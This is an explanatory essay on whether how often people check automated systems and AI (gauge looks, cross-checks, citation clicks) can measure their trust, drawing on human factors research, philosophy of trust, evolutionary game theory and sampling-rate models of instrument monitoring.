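# Checking behaviour as a measure of trust in automation and AI

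## Trust, reliance and the kinds of checking

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have investigated trust in automation since the 1980s, and AI researchers have since taken up the subject. Researchers want to know how much people trust an autopilot, an alarm system or a chatbot, and whether that trust fits what the system can do. Nobody can observe trust directly, so many researchers infer it from behaviour, including how often someone looks at a display, consults raw data or opens a cited source to check whether the system is right. They treat infrequent checking as a sign of high trust.

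Two hypothetical operators at a chemical plant use the same decision aid, a system that offers a diagnosis or recommendation which a person may accept or reject. When something goes wrong, the aid names the likely fault and proposes a repair. Operator A reads the pressure and flow gauges before each repair, while Operator B starts the repair as soon as the diagnosis appears. Over a month, the aid gives each operator five diagnoses, and both carry out every repair it proposes. An observer who reviews the plant's records concludes that B trusts the aid more than A does.

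The records show that both operators made all the proposed repairs and that only A looked at the gauges first. They do not include what either operator thinks of the aid, so any claim about that is the observer's inference.

### An attitude and two behaviours

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do what a person needs when its failure could harm them. This simplifies the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), in which uncertainty and vulnerability are both essential. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's actions or output, whatever one's attitude to it. Checking is also a behaviour, and includes any act that tests whether the system is right. In these terms, A and B rely on the aid equally but check it to different degrees, and their trust remains unknown.

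Some other writers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, as the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman did in 1995, and a few define it as the risky behaviour itself. The supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* report that nine studies (11%) used Lee and See's definition or a matching one and five (6%) used Mayer's, so neither dominates. If trust were the behaviour itself, in this case going ahead without looking, B would trust the aid more by definition and the observer would have nothing left to infer.

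Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance because a researcher who calls reliance "trust" cannot separate the effect of trust on behaviour from the effects of other causes. They borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour.

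People also rely on systems they do not trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI as "terrible at math" but still used it because it was the only help available when they were stuck at two in the morning. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls such cases "reliance without trust". Its example of reliance in general is a physician who accepts a medical AI's predictions, which she could do with a great deal of trust or almost none.

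When studies blur the distinction between trust and reliance, their results become hard to compare. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments from 2019 in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with the help of a machine's predictions. The experimenters defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction, and found that certain explanations raised it. In the second, people studied an algorithm for university admissions and filled in a questionnaire about trust, and the explanations made no difference to their answers. Both experiments claimed to measure trust, but the first measured reliance, so the results need not conflict.

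Reliance can be measured without asking people about trust. One measure, weight of advice, divides the distance a person moves towards the advice by the distance they could have moved. Someone who first values a house at 200,000, hears 240,000 from an AI system and settles on 230,000 has moved 30,000 out of a possible 40,000, a weight of 0.75. The weight would be the same if they had spent an hour comparing recent sales first, so a measure of reliance can miss checking altogether. Researchers increasingly collect both objective and subjective data. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments selected for their objective measures of how well people rely on AI advice, and 20 of those also included subjective measures.

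### Reliability, misses and false alarms

Checking is a search for errors, and the number of errors to find depends on the system's reliability, which is the share of cases it gets right. Suppose an alarm system examines a plant 100 times and a fault is present 10 times. The alarm sounds for 8 of the faults and stays silent for the other 2, which are misses. It also sounds on 8 of the 90 occasions when there is no fault, and these are false alarms. The system is right in 90 cases, 8 with a fault and 82 without, so its reliability is 90%.

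An alarm that never sounds would also be 90% reliable, with no false alarms and all 10 faults missed. An operator therefore cannot tell from reliability alone where to look. The system is silent during a miss, so only someone already watching the plant will catch it. A false alarm alerts the operator, who can then read the gauges before acting. A diagnostic aid can also detect a real fault but misidentify it.

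Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, give an imaginary medical case of a miss. A clinical system rates a patient's risk of colon cancer as very low and advises against a colonoscopy, but the patient insists on having one and it reveals cancerous polyps. Their experiment used a simpler task, in which participants studied a set of pictures and then, in 40 trials, had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. An aid suggested the left or the right one. It was wrong in 12 trials at 70% reliability, 8 at 80% and 4 at 90%. Because the aid always had to pick one of the two pictures, the terms miss and false alarm do not apply to it. They went no lower than 70% because an earlier meta-analysis had found that automation tends to improve people's performance above that level and may do harm below it.

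### Monitoring, cross-checking and source-checking

Monitoring means looking repeatedly at a running process or display to notice a failure. It continues even when nothing has happened, and individual looks are not tied to particular decisions. Researchers usually express it as a sampling rate, the number of looks at an information source per unit of time. An operator who glances at a gauge 30 times in ten minutes samples it three times a minute. Ordinary software does not record glances, so researchers need an eye tracker, a camera, or a display that stays hidden until the operator presses a key.

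Cross-checking means comparing a particular recommendation or output with independent information before acting on it. Operator A does this when she reads the gauges between the diagnosis and the repair. If she read the same gauges every few minutes on a quiet afternoon, she would be monitoring, so the two kinds of checking have to be told apart by their timing. When operators must open a menu or press a button to see the raw data, the computer logs the time of each access, and a researcher can see which readings an operator opened before accepting a diagnosis and which she did not.

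Source-checking applies to AI systems that answer questions in prose. The person opens or inspects the sources that an answer cites, or looks for others. They usually do this after getting the answer. They may then make a decision, or they may have none to make, since many people ask a chatbot questions without having to act on the reply. Source-checking is usually recorded as a click on a citation. A new search in another window also counts, but it won't appear in the chatbot's log.

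The three kinds of record use different units: looks per minute, accesses to raw data per recommendation, and clicks per answer or per citation. Someone who opens one of the five sources under an answer has a click rate of 20% if the researcher counts citations, and 100% if the researcher counts answers with at least one click. Neither figure can be converted into looks per minute, so "checked less" can mean different things in different studies.

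### Why researchers do not simply ask

The obvious way to learn whether B trusts the aid is to ask him. Most studies ask their participants, often with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable", which people rate from 1 to 7.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that a twelve-item trust questionnaire interrupts the work and may influence it, so researchers tend to give it only after a block of trials or the whole task. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, cite an experiment on mental workload in which repeated use of a six-item questionnaire raised the workload by 18%. McGrath and colleagues have since tested a three-item version of the trust scale, which still interrupts the task, but more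 briefly.

Answers also depend on the wording. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the twelve-item scale skews towards positive ratings, and counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. According to the expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), Jian and colleagues tested single words while developing the scale, but the finished version consists of full statements, and they did not report how they got from the words to the statements. Trust questionnaires may not measure just one thing. When Scharowski, Perrig and von Felten had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI on a questionnaire meant to give a single score, the answers fell into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust.

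The results of the picture experiment depended on the scale used to measure trust. After the last trial, participants marked their trust on a slider and then filled in two questionnaires. Average trust on the slider was 17 points higher in the group with the 80% reliable aid than in the group with the 70% aid, while the two questionnaire averages were each about 3 points higher. Between the 80% and 90% groups, the slider average rose by 8 points and the questionnaire averages by 11 and 16. The first improvement in reliability therefore appears to matter more on the slider, and the second on the questionnaires. Some of this difference may be chance, as there were only 75 people across the three groups and individuals varied widely.

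Finally, a questionnaire at the end gives only one value for trust, although trust changes throughout the task. Yang and colleagues asked for a slider rating after every trial and found that wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, depending on whether the participant's own first and final answers were right, while correct advice raised it by only 1.2 to 1.9. Two people can therefore finish with the same score after their trust has changed in very different ways. Frequent ratings capture these changes but keep interrupting the participant. Most participants finished the 40 trials in about nine minutes, so they were asked about trust roughly every 13 seconds. That is tolerable in a laboratory but hard to imagine in a control room or a moving car. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, made this argument for drivers of automated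 vehicles and proposed using where drivers look, together with the electrical activity of their skin, as a real-time measure. An eye tracker or a click log can record behaviour in the background without interrupting people to ask questions.

### Where checking stands among the measures of trust

Kohn and colleagues searched three databases for experiments on trust in automation up to June 2020, added works that specialists recommended, and sorted the measures they found into self-report, behavioural and physiological. They report 30 types of measure but describe 29, of which 16 are self-report, nine behavioural and four physiological.

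Several of the behavioural measures record how far people go along with a system. Compliance is acting on an alarm or recommendation, which is needless when the alarm is false. Reliance, which Kohn and colleagues use in a narrower sense than the one above, is leaving the system alone while no alarm sounds. If the system has missed a problem, a person who relies on it fails to act when action is needed. Delegation is handing over a task that one could do oneself, and in the economic trust game, people stake money on their machine partner. Other measures are intervention (taking back control), two measures of time, and the joint performance of person and machine. The ninth is verification, which is confirming that the system's actions or recommendations are accurate.

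Verification includes both cross-checking advice and monitoring a system's performance. But when researchers record monitoring with an eye tracker, the review lists it among the physiological measures, with heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity. The review acknowledges this overlap and describes gaze as a physiological expression of verification. It does not cover source-checking, because its search ended before chatbots that cite web pages came into wide use, but source-checking would count as verification under its definition.

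The review also places each measure within Mayer's model, which separates trust from what comes before and after it. In the model, a person's trust depends on how trustworthy they judge the other party to be and on their general tendency to trust. They take a risk if their trust outweighs the risk they perceive, and the outcome affects their next judgement. Questionnaires are meant to measure the judgement, the tendency or the trust itself. Behavioural measures capture the risk-taking that follows trust, and Kohn and colleagues concede that they are not, strictly speaking, measures of trust, although researchers commonly call them that.

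Verification is an inverse indicator of trust, meaning that it should fall as trust rises, whereas delegation and compliance should rise with trust. Intervention and the number of glances at an automated process are also inverse indicators. Questionnaires contain them too. If a person gives 6 out of 7 to "I am wary of the system", the researcher reverses the scale and adds 2 points to the trust score. The two time measures point in opposite directions. A long pause before accepting a recommendation counts as a sign of low trust, because the person seems to be weighing it up, while a slow reaction to a sudden event counts as a sign of high trust, because the person had left matters to the machine. Researchers therefore need a theory about what people do when they trust to decide how to interpret a long or short time.

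Operator A inspected the gauges before all five repairs, a verification rate of 1, and operator B inspected them before none, a rate of 0. If the trust score is 1 minus the verification rate, A has the lowest possible score and B the highest. This matches the observer's earlier conclusion, which was reached without calculating a score.

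## The argument that trusting means not checking

Scoring trust as 1 minus the verification rate makes sense only if people who trust more check less. Several philosophers make the stronger claim that not checking is part of what trusting is. On that view, operator B's leaving the gauges unread is part of trusting the aid, not merely a symptom of a hidden attitude.

### From goodwill to monitoring

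The idea comes from the moral philosopher Annette Baier. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she defined trust as accepting that another person could harm us through ill will or indifference, while not expecting them to. When we trust someone, we let them look after something we value and give them some discretion over how to do it. A parent lets a babysitter make many small decisions, but not, in Baier's example, the decision to paint the nursery purple. A parent who watched by camera and approved each decision would be keeping that discretion for herself. In *The Possibility of Sustaining Trust* (1994), Baier described trusting, on her account, as "willingness not to control and monitor the trusted".

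Willingness is an attitude, and someone can be willing not to monitor and still monitor for another reason. Later writers put more weight on what people do. This makes trust easier to measure, but someone who had no opportunity to check can more easily be mistaken for someone who trusts.

Baier's definition does not fit machines as it stands, because a decision aid has no good or ill will towards anyone. Some philosophers conclude that people can rely on AI but never trust it. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, replied that this follows only if one assumes that trust is a relation between humans. In another paper, *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2020), they left out goodwill and built their account of trust around monitoring. They use "monitoring" more broadly than human factors researchers do, to mean anything a person does to find out whether the system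 has done its job, including cross-checking and even asking a colleague for a second opinion.

They distinguished three forms of trust. A person with simple trust is ready to rely on a system without monitoring it but has no belief about whether it is trustworthy. Reflective trust is only the belief that the system is trustworthy. In paradigmatic trust, a person holds this belief and also relies on the system without monitoring it.

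Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, added conditions about causes. In the best kind of paradigmatic trust, the system's real trustworthiness causes a justified belief that it is trustworthy, and that belief leads the person to monitor less. They give the example of four physicians who use a medical AI. A trained physician has used it many times, has learned its patterns of error and hardly checks it. An enthusiast hardly checks it either, but only because colleagues praised it or because the interface is pleasant. A careful physician checks it a lot because he believes that it does what it promises as long as someone supervises it and catches the obvious mistakes. A newcomer, a few days into the job, also checks it a lot because he has no idea yet how good it is.

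Someone who saw only the record of checks could not tell the trained physician from the enthusiast, or the careful physician from the newcomer. The records from the chemical plant have the same limitation.

In another of Ferrario and Loi's examples, a dermatologist and an AI disagree about an image of a skin lesion. The dermatologist asks the AI for an explanation, sees that the pixels with the most influence on its prediction lie far from the lesion, and follows his own judgement. Looking at the explanation was a check, so the definition has the odd consequence that he trusted the AI less than if he had not looked. His patient, however, now has more reason to trust the doctor and the AI as a pair without checking them, because the doctor catches some of the AI's mistakes.

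One objection is that checking can build trust. An operator who reads the gauges for a month and finds the aid right every time has good reason to stop checking. Ferrario and Loi answer that past checks can raise trust only in later encounters, and that trust stays as low as it was during the month of checking. A researcher who accepts this needs to know when the checks took place as well as how many there were. Sixty checks in the first week and none in the next two months suggest growing trust, but the same number spread over sixty days at one a day does not.

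### Trust as a quantity

Philosophers commonly treat trust as reliance plus something else, but disagree about what else it requires. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, instead treats trust as a property that every act of reliance has to some degree. The fewer resources people use to monitor a system they rely on, the more they trust it. He takes this from the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, who argued in 2010 that trust reduces the effort an agent needs to reach a goal. He also quotes Baier, who wrote in a 2013 essay that trust involves "economizing on monitoring".

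Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a pulmonologist who uses an AI to look for signs of COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues are equally good at following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. But Bob also studies the system's documentation, interrupts other doctors on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and gets a data engineer to build him an interface for inspecting the model. He spends far more time and effort than his colleagues to make decisions that are no better, and on Ferrario's account he trusts the AI less than they do.

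Ferrario treats monitoring as one of two factors that set the level of trust. The other is the gain a person expects from relying on the system, which he takes from a mathematical model he published with Loi and Viganò in 2023. Trust rises with expected gain, which depends on how confident the person is that the system will perform well. If two doctors make the same checks and have the same amount to gain, the more confident one trusts more. This seriously limits any attempt to measure trust by checks alone, because a log does not record confidence. Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically, and that it still lacks an account of how people form the probabilities it uses.

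### Why it can pay to stop checking

Defining trust as checking less does not explain when checking less is a good idea. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, studied this question using evolutionary game theory, in which players in a population tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Pairs of players meet for many rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, a customer's shopping assistant cooperates if it recommends what suits the customer and defects if it pushes a more expensive product. When both players cooperate, each earns 1 point, and when both defect, neither earns anything. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting earns more points in any single round whatever the partner does.

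Most models of this kind let players see what their partner did without losing points. Han and colleagues deducted points for looking, normally 0.25 per check. In tit-for-tat, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move, which requires a check in every round. Their trust-based strategy starts in the same way, but the player keeps a tally of the partner's cooperative moves minus defections. Once the tally reaches a threshold, the player cooperates every time and checks only with a fixed probability. If a check uncovers a defection, the player returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

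Suppose two partners play 100 rounds, neither ever defects, and each check deducts 0.25 points. A player who checks every round loses 25 points. A player who checks the first 10 rounds and then one round in ten makes 19 checks and loses 4.75 points. In general, if each check deducts *c* points and a player checks each of the first *t* rounds, then checks with probability *p* in each remaining round of an *r*-round game, the expected loss with a faithful partner is *c* × [*t* + *p*(*r* − *t*)].

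The saving of 20.25 points comes with a risk, because some partners cooperate for ten rounds, until they have won the player's trust, and then always defect. A player who checks every round loses 1 point before finding out. A player who checks one round in ten loses about 10 points on average, because the defections continue for about 1/*p* rounds before a check reveals them.

Han and colleagues included such exploiters in their population, along with players who used tit-for-tat, always cooperated or always defected. With 50 rounds, a threshold of 3 and later checks in a quarter of rounds, the trust-based strategy was the most common as long as each check took no more than about 0.3 points from the checking player's payoff. Tit-for-tat also did well when checks took no points, but it declined quickly as the deduction grew, and when the deduction was large, most players always defected.

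The success of the trust-based strategy also depended on the stakes and the length of the game. In games of about 20 rounds, it did best at medium stakes. At very low stakes, cooperation earned too little to offset the cost of checking, and at very high stakes, a single betrayal was so profitable that exploiters took over. The strategy succeeded over a wider range of stakes in longer games, because many rounds of cooperation made up for an occasional betrayal.

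*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to two games that are more favourable to cooperation. In the Snowdrift game, defecting against a cooperator still gives the highest payoff, but cooperating with a defector is better than mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, and the risk is being the only one to cooperate. The trust-based strategy was common in all three games, but it raised overall cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high. It made little difference in the Stag Hunt, because players who always cooperated could do well without losing any payoff to checking.

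They also let players make mistakes, so that someone who meant to cooperate sometimes defected. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one mistake sets off retaliation and cooperation breaks down. A trust-based player misses many of these mistakes because it isn't checking, and keeps cooperating. Errors still made the trust-based strategy less common and unconditional defection more common, although a considerable share of players used the trust-based strategy even when 5% of moves were mistakes. But at error rates up to 10%, having trust-based strategies in the population helped cooperation at least as much as without errors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it helped most at rates of 2% to 3%, and in the Stag Hunt it helped only when there were errors.

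This benefit of not looking depends on having a partner who retaliates. A diagnostic aid does not retaliate, so an operator who overlooks one of its errors preserves no cooperation and carries out the wrong repair. The saving in time and effort applies much more directly to machines.

Perret and colleagues conclude that experimenters can measure trust by how often someone chooses to pay for a check. They suggest, for example, giving people advice from a chatbot and charging them to verify it. The measure requires no access to anyone's thoughts, so it would work for both people and AI agents. But their own model gives a reason not to rely on the number of checks alone. Players who always defect never check, because nothing they found out would change their next move. Similarly, an operator who ignores every diagnosis has no reason to test one, and judged only by his number of checks, he would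 appear as trusting as operator B. Perret and colleagues count only conditional strategies as trust, in which players check less after their partner has cooperated for a while. An experimenter would need to look for the same decline and confirm that the person was still relying on the system.

### From fewer checks to more trust

If trust is an attitude, the observer at the chemical plant needs an argument to get from the records to a claim about trust:

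1. People check a system more when they expect more errors from it.
2. Nothing else that affects checking differs between the cases under comparison.
3. Every act in the record is a real check, and no real checks are missing from it.
4. Therefore, the person who checks less expects fewer errors and, in that sense, trusts the system more.

Premise 1 is plausible for people who might act on the system's advice, but it fails for people who expect so many errors that they ignore the advice, like the operator who tests no diagnoses.

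Premise 2 is the hardest to satisfy. Operator A may have more time than B, or a supervisor who insists on gauge readings, and B's gauges may be in another building. Perret and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which people monitored a partner less once they had to pay for the information. Comparing the same operator's checks in March and June removes some differences, such as training before March, but the workload may have changed in between.

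Premise 3 can be false in two ways. Operator A may open the gauge display without reading it, so the computer logs a check that never happened. Operator B may confirm the diagnosis by the sound of a pump, a check that the computer doesn't log.

The game models cannot support any of these premises, because the modellers assumed all three. A player's tally of the partner's past behaviour determines when the player starts checking less often, every player loses the same amount of payoff for each check, and Han and colleagues assume that a check always reveals what the partner did. The models offer a reason why people who trust might check less, but whether less checking reflects trust is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between workplaces.

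Many observers want to go further and say that B checks too little. That takes another premise:

5. There is a standard of how much checking is enough, and this person falls short of it.

The first four steps don't supply the standard. They could establish that B trusts the aid more than A does, but not that B checks too little, because A may be wasting time on gauges that never contradict the diagnosis. Checking too little also doesn't by itself prove too much trust, since premise 2 may fail here as well.

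Han and colleagues' model does contain a standard, the checking probability at which the trust-based strategy is most successful. This probability depends on the circumstances. When checks don't reduce the checker's payoff, the best policy is to check every round. When they do, the best probability lies between the extremes, because frequent checks reduce the payoff more and rare ones give exploiters more time. If each check reduces the payoff only slightly and players still make very few, adding trust-based strategies to the population can even reduce cooperation. Whether it is reckless to check only one round in ten may therefore depend on the partner.

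### A user who cannot check and a pilot who must

Suppose operator C considers the aid unreliable. One night the gauge display fails, the aid reports a blocked valve, and C has instructions to act on every diagnosis. He carries out the repair, worried that it is the wrong one. His verification rate is 0, which gives him the highest possible trust score.

Baier described a similar situation in 1986. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, people may have to keep buying there, though they do so with suspicion and anxiety. "We can still rely where we no longer trust", Baier wrote. On her later definition, C does not trust the aid either, because he goes without checks only because he has to, not because he is willing to.

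Ferrario and Loi also exclude operator C, and they would exclude some people who think much better of their system. They describe a physician who has read good test results for a medical AI and rightly believes in it, but who is not free to supervise it and wishes he were. The physician lacks warranted paradigmatic trust because his belief is not what keeps him from monitoring. Operator C does not have simple trust either, because that requires having no belief about the system's trustworthiness, and he believes the aid is untrustworthy.

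C fits Ferrario's later account less well. If all reliance involves some trust, C must trust the aid a little, although he would deny it, and his trust is low only because he lacks confidence. The measure that Perret and colleagues propose does not apply to C, because it records whether someone chooses to check and he had no choice. Researchers can avoid applying it to cases like his by excluding occasions when checking was impossible, but only if the log records which ones they were.

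A pilot may have complete confidence in the autopilot but still compare its settings with the instruments after every change because her airline requires it. Her verification rate is then 1, and her trust score is the lowest possible. Baier's definition again gives the sensible result that she trusts the autopilot, since she is willing not to monitor it and checks only because of the rule.

Ferrario discusses the same problem through Bob, whose hospital prescribes a series of checks on the medical AI. Bob cannot drop them, but his trust can still grow as he becomes more confident in the system. The four physicians are less helpful here because the pilot, who believes in the system but monitors it heavily, falls into the same category as the careful physician, who checks because he thinks the AI needs supervision. Ferrario and Loi consider why a person refrains from monitoring before they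 call it paradigmatic trust, but their classification does not account for why a person monitors. It would need to do so to distinguish the pilot, who would stop checking if the rule disappeared, from the careful physician, who would continue.

A colleague who distrusts the autopilot has to make the same comparisons after the same changes, so the required checks cannot distinguish the two pilots. Any difference would have to appear in what they do beyond the procedure. For instance, the colleague might keep glancing at the altimeter during a long stretch of level flight.

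## How often an operator should look: models of sampling rate

Whether a pilot checks the altimeter too often or too rarely depends on how often she should check it. Human factors researchers have tried to calculate the right rate since the 1960s, and their models could provide the standard required for premise 5. The models also show how factors other than trust should affect a sensible operator's checking rate, which bears on premise 2.

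### Senders's dials

The psychologist John Senders used the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, from communication engineering, to predict how often people look at instruments. If a pointer swings back and forth once every ten seconds, someone who looks every ten seconds sees it at the same point each time and may think it is still. Under the theorem, they need to look at least twice per cycle to work out the movement.

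Real pointers move irregularly, but engineers can describe their movement as a sum of regular swings at different speeds. The frequency of the fastest swing is the signal's bandwidth, *W*, in cycles per second (hertz). An observer who wants to reconstruct the whole movement must look at the dial about 2*W* times a second. This is about one look a second if *W* is 0.48 Hz, and one every 17 seconds if *W* is 0.03 Hz. Senders's ideal observer therefore looks 16 times as often at the faster dial, even if both instruments work perfectly.

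Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, applied the same reasoning to a whole panel. For each dial, they multiplied the number of looks needed per second by the time each look takes, which grows with the accuracy required, and then added up the results. Four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz need 2.4 looks a second in total, so the average look can take no more than 0.42 seconds. If adding an instrument pushes the total above one second of looking per second, the operator has to neglect something, whether or not they trust it.

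Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe how Senders tested the model. Five undergraduates watched these four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit, while a camera filmed their eyes. On average they glanced at a dial 0.05 + 2.44*W* times a second, close to the theoretical 2*W*. In later experiments, five high school students with at least ten hours of training watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz, and the formula became 0.18 + 0.61*W*. The averages again lay almost exactly on a straight line (correlation 0.99), but its slope was much lower than the theory predicts. By this formula, the students looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as they needed to, and at the fastest only half as often.

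Senders thought that people might forget what a slow dial had shown and look again to refresh their memory. They might also see both a pointer's position and its speed, in which case they would need only *W* looks a second. Seeing speed cannot explain why the two panels gave such different slopes, since people could see it on both. The total load cannot explain it either, because the bandwidths of the six dials add up to the same 1.2 Hz as those of the four.

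The way glances were recorded may account for part of the shortfall on the fast dials. Two looks in a row at the same dial appear in the record as one long glance. If successive looks are independent and a quarter of them go to one dial, the recorded rate for that dial will be a quarter too low. Senders and colleagues derived a correction for this. In the six-dial experiments, it lowers the expected rate for the fastest dial from 0.96 to 0.58 glances a second, much closer to the 0.47 given by the students' formula. But it hardly changes the expected rate for the slowest dial, which the students still watched far more often than expected. It also makes the four-dial result harder to explain, because the glance rates there already exceeded 2*W*.

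Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and an eye tracker that recorded gaze 2,000 times a second, where Senders had used film at 12 frames a second. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar when a pointer crossed its threshold. The slopes ranged from 0.61*W* in the first video to 0.68*W* in the last, so the flat line also appears with a larger sample than Senders's five teenagers and with better equipment. The task was hard, and the students caught only about half of all crossings and 31% of those on the slowest dial.

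Senders held that his theory applied only to experienced observers, who had learned the bandwidth of each dial. The Delft students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial and still behaved like his trained participants. Eisma and colleagues concluded that people mostly respond to what the pointers are currently doing, but because the displays also differed, they could not establish why the two sets of results were so similar.

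### Looks that depend on the reading

Most operators want to know whether a value has left its acceptable range and don't need to reconstruct the signal. Senders and colleagues called checking for out-of-range values check-reading, and admitted that the people in the four-dial experiment had been doing it too. Those people still looked more often at dials with higher bandwidth because the pointers all varied by the same amount and had equally distant limits. An operator would need to look only rarely at a fast dial that never comes near its limit.

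Someone who is check-reading can use the last reading to decide when to look again. Jerome Elkind, one of Senders's co-authors, worked out how long they can safely wait. For example, a temperature might vary around 100 degrees with a standard deviation σ of 10 degrees and have an upper limit of 115. After a reading that is *Y* degrees above the average, the best forecast for a time *τ* later is *ρY* above the average, where *ρ* is the correlation between readings *τ* apart. The forecast error has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − *ρ*²), which grows as *ρ* falls. The operator should look again when the chance that the temperature is above the limit reaches the highest level they are willing to accept.

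Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance, and the correlation between readings falls to 37% after one minute and keeps decaying exponentially. The operator can wait 53 seconds after a reading of 100 degrees, but should look again about 4 seconds after a reading of 110. The first interval is 14 times as long as the second, though the operator's opinion of the plant may be the same in both cases. A researcher comparing two people's sampling rates therefore needs to know the gauge readings as well as how often each person looked.

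Senders could not test this idea because he had no synchronised record of gaze and pointers. Eisma and colleagues had such a record, and found that students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast movement also attracted the students' gaze. When the pointer of a slow dial briefly moved at about 40 degrees a second, they looked at that dial about as much as at the fast ones.

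In Elkind's model, the operator knows only what the last look revealed, but the students could apparently notice a moving pointer in their peripheral vision before they looked at it. In a pilot test with larger dials, one participant did the task satisfactorily while looking only at the centre of the screen. An eye tracker would have recorded no glances at any of the six dials, although the participant was monitoring them all. Premise 3, that the record contains every real check, can therefore be false even in a laboratory.

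### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

In 2003, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a model of gaze known as SEEV, after the initials of its four factors. In this model, people are more likely to look at an instrument when it stands out, for example because it flashes (salience), when they expect it to change often (expectancy), and when noticing the change matters (value). They are less likely to look when their eyes or head must move far to reach it (effort). Expectancy corresponds to bandwidth in Senders's model.

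In this model, trust can affect how often an operator looks only through expectancy. A pilot who comes to trust her autopilot expects fewer deviations from the set altitude. Her trust does not change how bright or close the altimeter is, or how dangerous an unnoticed loss of height would be. She may also look less because the airline has moved the altimeter (effort) or because the aircraft is high above any terrain (value), but neither of these reasons involves trust.

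Even expectancy reflects more than trust. People looked often at Senders's fast dials because the pointers moved a lot, though they had no reason to think the dials were faulty. An operator may similarly watch a pressure gauge closely during start-up, when pressure always changes, without doubting the controller.

The Delft experiment shows how much effort alone can affect how often people look. In one video, the fastest dial was at the top centre of the screen and the slowest at the bottom right. In another, the two were swapped. The students glanced at the fastest dial 0.55 times a second when it was in the centre and 0.43 times when it was in the corner. They glanced at the slowest dial 0.25 times a second in the centre and 0.13 times in the corner. A researcher who treated glances as an inverse measure of trust would conclude that the students trusted the slowest dial about twice as much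 when it was in the corner. Each arrangement appeared in only one video, with its own pointer movements, so some of the difference may have other causes. Across all seven videos, the slope did not fall steadily as the arrangement became more demanding, but the two easiest arrangements produced the steepest slopes.

Senders's experiments and the replication held value constant, since every dial was equally important. Michael Fleetwood varied it in 2005 by awarding different numbers of points for catching different pointers. He also made dials flash and imposed a delay before a new dial appeared. All three changes affected how long people looked at each dial, but each of his three experiments had only five participants.

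Researchers have disagreed about what an operator's looks mean since long before they used looks to measure trust. In 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues reported where 40 pilots looked during landings, and argued that the number of looks at an instrument showed how important it was. Neville Moray later objected that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments whose pointers moved fastest. Nobody had recorded the pointers' movements, so the data could not show whether pilots looked at an instrument because it was important (value) or because they expected its reading to change (expectancy). Eisma and colleagues add that the two may be hard to separate in principle, because people may assume that whatever moves fastest matters most.

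### When each look has a cost

SEEV lists the factors that affect looking but does not specify how many looks are enough. A model that does so must weigh the drawbacks of looking against the harm of missing something. In the model Jaime Carbonell proposed in 1966, the drawback of looking at one instrument is the risk of neglecting the others. Each instrument's risk is the probability that it has passed its limit multiplied by the loss if it has, and this risk grows until the operator looks at the instrument again. The best policy is always to look at the instrument with the highest risk, so an operator who follows it may stop looking at a pump simply because a boiler has become more urgent.

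The engineer Thomas Sheridan asked in 1970 how often a supervisor should sample a process when each sample has a cost. In a simplified version of his question, a machine fails silently, on average λ times an hour, and an operator looks at it every *T* hours. Each look costs *c*, and a failure costs *L* for every hour it goes undetected.

The operator makes 1/*T* looks an hour, at a cost of *c*/*T*. A failure can happen at any point between two looks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, an approximation that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also uses. The expected loss per hour is therefore λ*LT*/2, and the total cost per hour is

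*c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2.

As *T* grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*L*/2, equals zero, which gives the best interval:

*T*\* = √(2*c*/λ*L*).

Moray and Inagaki call monitoring at the optimal rate "eutactic". The rule for the optimal rate applies only to monitoring, because an operator deciding whether to cross-check a single diagnosis has no interval between checks to choose.

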